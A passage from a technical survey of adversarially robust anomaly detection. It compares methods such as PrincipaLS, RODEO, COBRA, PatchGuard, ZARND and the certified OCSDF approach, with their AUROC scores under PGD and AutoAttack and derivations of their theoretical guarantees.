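For a 32 × 32 image, their encoder outputs a 4 × 4 grid with several hundred values at each position. Let $z_i$ be the list of values at position $i$. The first principal-component step keeps only the position's coordinate along a single learned direction $u$,

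$$t_i=\langle z_i-\mu,\,u\rangle,$$

which leaves 16 numbers. The second step treats these 16 numbers as one vector and keeps its coordinates along eight learned directions. PrincipaLS then reverses both steps to restore the original size and passes the result to the decoder. All the information that the decoder receives about an image is therefore in eight numbers.

The directions are computed from normal data and stay fixed after training, so an attacker can change the eight numbers but not the directions. If the normal class is the digit 8, the decoder should produce some form of 8 whatever the input, so an altered 3 still has a large reconstruction error and an altered 8 has a fairly small one. PrincipaLS also uses adversarial training on normal examples.

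| Data | Budget | PrincipaLS, no attack | PrincipaLS, PGD | Adversarial training alone, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 97.3 | 70.6 | 35.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 90.9 | 61.3 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.7 | 24.6 | 14.5 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 63.8 | 24.3 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder barely separates the classes even without an attack, so a defence has little separation to preserve. Adding PrincipaLS to six other autoencoder-based detectors gave almost the same result there, between 24.2 and 25.2.

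Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for PrincipaLS. One searches for inputs that the filter's two principal-component steps leave unchanged. The other pushes the filtered features away from those of the unaltered image. Neither did more damage than ordinary PGD, and giving the extra objectives more weight made the attacks weaker. This is limited evidence of robustness, because ordinary PGD already computes its gradients through both steps and directly optimizes the anomaly score, so adding a second objective may only make it less effective.

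A more thorough attack by other researchers is a better check. In the RODEO experiments, Mirzaei and colleagues attacked PrincipaLS with 1,000 steps from ten starting points and got 23.6 on CIFAR-10, close to the original figure. But *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result on MVTec-AD fell from 24.3 under 100 steps of PGD to 12.6 under AutoAttack.

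### RODEO: generating the missing anomalies

RODEO supplies the anomalies that adversarial training lacks. It needs a name for the normal class, such as "screw", and looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail", then adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". A diffusion model adds noise to a real photograph of a screw and removes it, while CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, steers the result towards one of these words or phrases. The amount of noise varies at random, so some generated images stay close to the original and others differ a lot. A final filter discards images that CLIP scores as too similar to a screw.

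RODEO's detector is an ordinary classifier with an extra class for generated outliers. RODEO trains it adversarially on both the normal data and the outliers, and the classifier's output for the extra class is the anomaly score.

Mirzaei and colleagues use a simple Gaussian model to argue that training outliers should be close to the normal data. Normal inputs are centred on the origin, test anomalies on $a$ and training outliers on $a'$, all with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best robust classifier places its boundary halfway between the origin and $a'$. If θ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate under an L2 attack of size ε are

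$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\varepsilon\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\Phi\!\left(\|a\|\cos\theta-\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\varepsilon\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Suppose the anomalies are 4 units from the origin, the training outliers lie in the same direction, and ε = 0.5.

| Distance of training outliers | Boundary | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
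| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

Their theorem covers outliers that are at least as far away as the anomalies. It shows that, for a small ε, the sum of the two error rates grows with the outliers' distance. The theorem does not cover the first row, which shows that outliers can also be too close.

The distance of the outliers changes only the position of the boundary. The classifier ranks inputs by their position along the direction of $a'$, and that ranking is the same in all four rows, so the AUROC is the same too. Mirzaei and colleagues report AUROC in their experiments, so the argument explains less than it seems to.

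The second argument, for diverse outliers, does concern the ranking. If all the training outliers lie on one side of the normal data, the classifier accepts everything on the opposite side. When the clusters are very tight, it misses every anomaly there, so if such anomalies make up half the test set, the error rate is 50%. If the outliers cover a whole sphere around the normal data, the best boundary is a sphere of half that radius. It catches anomalies in every direction, provided they are as far from the normal data as the training outliers were.

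The experiments give better evidence for both properties. Mirzaei and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and changed only the outliers. Each cell shows the AUROC without an attack, followed by the AUROC under a 1,000-step PGD attack. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the small images and 2/255 for the large ones.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
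| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 41.9 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 64.6 / 0.0 |
| RODEO's generated images | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 61.5 / 14.9 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs worked almost as well as generated images, as expected when the normal data are also photographs. The generator helped much more on digits and brain scans, which look nothing like ImageNet images. AutoAttack lowered RODEO's CIFAR-10 score only slightly further, to 69.3.

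Training against attacks lowers RODEO's score on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 5.7 points compared with the same classifier trained without them. RODEO also fails on manufacturing defects. Its training images show different or damaged objects, whereas a defect in MVTec-AD may be a small scratch on an otherwise perfect screw.

### Training on imitation defects

Two methods from 2025 create anomalies by damaging normal images in ways that change what the images show, and they are much better at detecting defects. DROCC also generated negatives from normal examples, but it moved them a fixed distance through the input space.

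Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) introduced COBRA in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It applies at least two harsh transformations to a normal image, such as shuffling its pieces, pasting one part over another or blurring it heavily. Some transformed images may still look normal, so COBRA estimates how likely each one is under a model of normal features and keeps transforming it until it is less likely than about 95% of normal images.

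COBRA then trains with a contrastive loss. The usual version pushes all different images apart, even when both are normal, which doesn't help separate normal data from anomalies. COBRA adds a term that pushes each normal image away from its own damaged copy. The attacks during training work against this separation, so the network has to learn a wide margin between normal images and damaged copies.

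On MVTec-AD, COBRA scored 89.1 without an attack and 75.1 under PGD with a budget of 2/255. When it was trained without damaged images, its score under attack was only 10.8. Training with cut-and-paste damage alone raised that score to 70.8, so most of the gain came from a simple imitation of a defect. Damaged images mattered less on CIFAR-10, where anomalies are different objects, and raised the score under attack from 50.3 to 62.3 at a budget of 4/255.

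COBRA's AUROC rose under attack from 92.8 to 96.4 on MNIST and from 60.7 to 84.9 on the carpet images in MVTec-AD. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the strongest possible attack would never raise the AUROC, and these tests must have used a weaker one. Replacing the carpet score with 60.7 would lower the MVTec-AD average by only 1.6 points, to 73.5. But an attack that failed so badly on carpets may have missed damaging changes in other categories too.

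In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained classifier to find the foreground object in each image, then distort a single rotated rectangle whose sides are 5% to 30% of the image's. Because they know which pixels they changed, they can train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, to score each patch separately. They train it adversarially, with an extra loss term that encourages each patch to draw on information from many others. They added this term because they had noticed that the network lost less accuracy under attack on images where its patches did this.

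PatchGuard scored 88.1 on MVTec-AD without an attack and 71.1 under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, four times COBRA's budget. Nafez and colleagues measured 4.9 for RODEO and 10.6 for PrincipaLS at 8/255. However, COBRA and PatchGuard both train on artificial anomalies that roughly resemble the test anomalies. A detector trained on distorted rectangles may be much less robust on defects that leave the texture intact, such as a missing or misplaced part.

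### Using features from another network

Another way to handle the lack of anomalies is to learn robustness on a different task. ZARND, the method in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, uses a ResNet-18 network that others had adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs, without training it further. It stores the network's features for the normal images and scores a new input by summing the distances from its features to the nearest few stored ones.

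Mirzaei and colleagues also ran the method on an ordinary pretrained ResNet-18. The ordinary features scored 93.9 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and fell to 0.0, a complete reversal of the ranking, under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The robust features scored about four points lower on unaltered images, at 89.7, but fell only to 62.4 under the same attack and 60.6 under AutoAttack. On MVTec-AD, ZARND reached only 30.1 under attack at 2/255, probably because features for recognising whole objects are of little use for detecting scratches.

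These scores may overstate ZARND's robustness. When the COBRA experiments attacked it at the same budget, with 1,000 steps from ten starting points, its CIFAR-10 score fell to 56.0. Nearest-neighbour scores are hard to attack because the nearest neighbour can change at every step, which makes the gradient erratic. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* avoids this problem by training a small network to predict the nearest-neighbour distance and attacking that prediction. The descriptions of ZARND's own tests and the COBRA retest don't mention such a substitute.

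The few-shot detector uses features from DINOv2, a vision network with no robust training, and has as few as one to eight normal images. It adds two defences. The first scores eight slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the median score at each location. DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a shift of up to 7 pixels can misalign an attack tuned to that grid. The second is a small network that learns, using only the available normal images, to turn the features of noisy or attacked images back into those of the originals.

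Given four normal images per category, the detector scored 97.7 on MVTec-AD without an attack. Under PGD at 8/255, the two defences raised its score from 25.8 to 76.2, but that attack did not take them into account. A second attack, designed for the defences, averaged its gradients over random shifts and computed them through the feature-cleaning network. It lowered the score to 67.1. On VisA, another dataset of manufactured objects, the score was 62.5 under the second attack and 61.8 under the first, so the second was no stronger there. Both attacks took few steps compared with those in the other studies, and a longer search might lower the scores further.

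### How far to trust the attacked scores

PrincipaLS and the few-shot detector add a filter at test time, so a fair test needs an attack that accounts for the filter, and both have been tested against one. RODEO, COBRA and PatchGuard change only how the network learns, and ZARND changes only which network it uses, so an attack on their final anomaly score already accounts for the defence. That does not guarantee that the attack searches thoroughly. RODEO, ZARND and COBRA were also tested against AutoAttack, and PatchGuard against two attacks besides PGD.

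Scores from different studies still can't be compared closely. Undefended Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 22.4 at a budget of 8/255 in the RODEO experiments, but 8.7 at 4/255 in the COBRA experiments. A larger budget should lower the AUROC at least as much, and both studies used 1,000 attack steps from ten starting points, so the attacks or the networks must have differed in some other way. Such differences may also explain a ten-point gap between two defences in separate papers.

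Some recent work does not test detector-aware attacks. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) protects medical models, such as those that predict a patient's blood glucose. It assumes an attacker who alters sensor readings to mislead the prediction and doesn't know that a detector is checking them. ROAST simulates attacks on every patient's data, picks out the patients whose predictions change least, and trains the detector on their readings and some attacked versions of those readings. The idea is that these patients have more regular readings, so an attack stands out more clearly.

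Compared with training on all patients, ROAST raised the share of attacks caught by an average of 16.2% for attackers without access to the prediction model and 3.93% for attackers with full access to it. Only for the nearest-neighbour detector did this increase the share of alerts that were false alarms. The main results also include a one-class SVM, and additional tests include Deep SVDD. As in the tests of altered stop signs and speech, the attacker never tries to lower the anomaly score.

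### Certified AUROC

Scores under attack are only upper limits on a detector's robustness. A certificate gives a lower limit. Béthune and colleagues obtain one with *one-class signed distance functions* (OCSDF), which use a 1-Lipschitz network. The output of such a network never changes by more than the input does:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|_2\quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } z.$$

The network has this property because its weight matrices preserve a vector's length and its activation function sorts values instead of cutting them off.

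The network learns the signed distance to the boundary of the normal data, which is positive inside and negative outside. If normal data filled the interval from −1 to 1, the signed distance would be 1 at the point 0 and −2 at the point 3. If the data lie on a surface with no thickness, as in the strictest form of the manifold assumption, the signed distance is 0 on the surface and minus the distance to the surface everywhere else. In this method, a *higher* output means a more normal input.

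Learning the boundary requires negatives. Béthune and colleagues start from random points in the input space, which in high dimensions almost never look like normal data, and move each one part of the way towards the network's current boundary. The network then trains on normal examples ($y=1$) and these negatives ($y=-1$) with the loss

$$\lambda\max\{0,\;m-y f(x)\}-y f(x).$$

The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin $m$ of it, and the second pushes the two groups' outputs as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. If the negatives fill the space outside the normal data except for a narrow gap, the output of the best network within this limit equals the signed distance up to the constant $m$. Unlike DROCC, the method doesn't need a fixed radius for its negatives.

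To derive the certificate, take a normal input with output $f_1$ and an anomaly with output $f_0$. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower the first to $f_1-\varepsilon$ at worst and raise the second to $f_0+\varepsilon$ at worst. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε, so the pair stays in the right order if $f_1-f_0>2\varepsilon$. The certified AUROC is the share of pairs that pass this test. If $F_0$ is the cumulative distribution of the anomalies' outputs and $p_1$ the density of the normal inputs' outputs, it equals

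$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}F_0(t)\,p_1(t+2\varepsilon)\,dt.$$

Béthune and colleagues print $p_1(t-2\varepsilon)$, which must be a mistake, because this expression would widen every gap and make the detector look better under stronger attacks. Their reported scores fall as ε grows, as they should.

Suppose the outputs of both groups are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, and their means are 0.4 apart. The difference between a random normal output and a random anomalous one then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx0.283$, so the certified AUROC is

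$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4-2\varepsilon}{0.283}\right).$$

This gives a score of 92 with no attack, 76 at ε = 0.1 and 50 at ε = 0.2. With the printed sign, the score at ε = 0.1 would be 98.

The calculation uses only the detector's ordinary outputs, so it takes no more computation than a standard AUROC. Its result also holds for every attack within the budget, including future ones.

### What the certificate costs

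| L2 budget | 0 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 78.4 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 22.5 |

These certified scores from Béthune and colleagues are respectable for digits but vary a lot from digit to digit. At the largest budget, the detectors for 0 and 1 still have a certified AUROC of 96.2, while the detector for 2 has 14.1.

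These budgets are measured in the L2 norm, so they are much smaller than they look. An L2 budget of 36/255, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, changes each pixel by about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. An attack that may change every pixel by up to 8 steps can have an L2 norm more than six times as large as that budget.

On CIFAR-10, the certified AUROC falls to 50 at a budget of about 14/255, equivalent to changing every colour value by a quarter of a brightness step. The Gaussian formula reproduces the CIFAR-10 row to within a point if the mean gap is 0.11 and the difference between two outputs has a standard deviation of 0.59. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 units apart on the same scale, so the network converts very little of the distance between images into a difference in output between normal and anomalous ones.

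The Lipschitz limit only partly explains OCSDF's low scores on images. OCSDF also learns a distance in pixel space, and Béthune and colleagues describe it as a compact version of nearest-neighbour search. Its score of 57.4 without an attack is close to the 59.5 that nearest neighbours scored in the DROCC experiments. When trained on cats and tested on dogs, it barely exceeded 55. Béthune and colleagues suggest replacing Euclidean distance with one better suited to images, and note that it is still hard to build convolutional layers that keep the gradient's length at exactly 1. OCSDF gives up less performance on tabular data, where its average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods was slightly ahead of the one-class SVM's.

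The certificate guarantees almost nothing at the budgets that other studies use. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, at which the certified AUROC is practically zero. An attack with this budget in the RODEO experiments reduced OCSDF's AUROC to 22.9. The true worst-case AUROC lies between these two figures. On MNIST, OCSDF's AUROC under the same attack was 60.8, well above Deep SVDD's 10.8 but far below RODEO's 94.6.

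Such a bound can also exist for networks that aren't 1-Lipschitz. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) proves one for a tabular anomaly detector. Its network $g$ learns to output $-x$ for each normal input $x$, and the anomaly score is the size of the error, $\|g(x)+x\|_2$. If $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the score is $(L+1)$-Lipschitz. Two inputs whose scores differ by more than $2(L+1)\varepsilon$ therefore keep their order when each is perturbed by at most $\varepsilon$.

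The detector had the best average rank among 45 methods on 47 datasets, but those experiments measured accuracy and speed, not resistance to attack. The bound's value depends on $L$, and the training loss has no term that keeps $L$ small. When Béthune and colleagues trained ordinary networks on simple two-dimensional data, the outputs changed at least 27 times as fast as the inputs in the best case and 1,421 times in the worst. With $L=27$ and ε = 0.1, the guarantee would apply only if two scores differed by more than 5.6.

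The bound can also be loose. A network that returned exactly $-x$ for every input $x$ would have $L=1$, so the bound would allow the score to change twice as fast as the input, even though the score would always be zero. Like a collapsed Deep SVDD, that network would be perfectly robust but unable to detect anything. The study reports that this does not happen in practice, and suggests spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, as one way to keep $L$ small.
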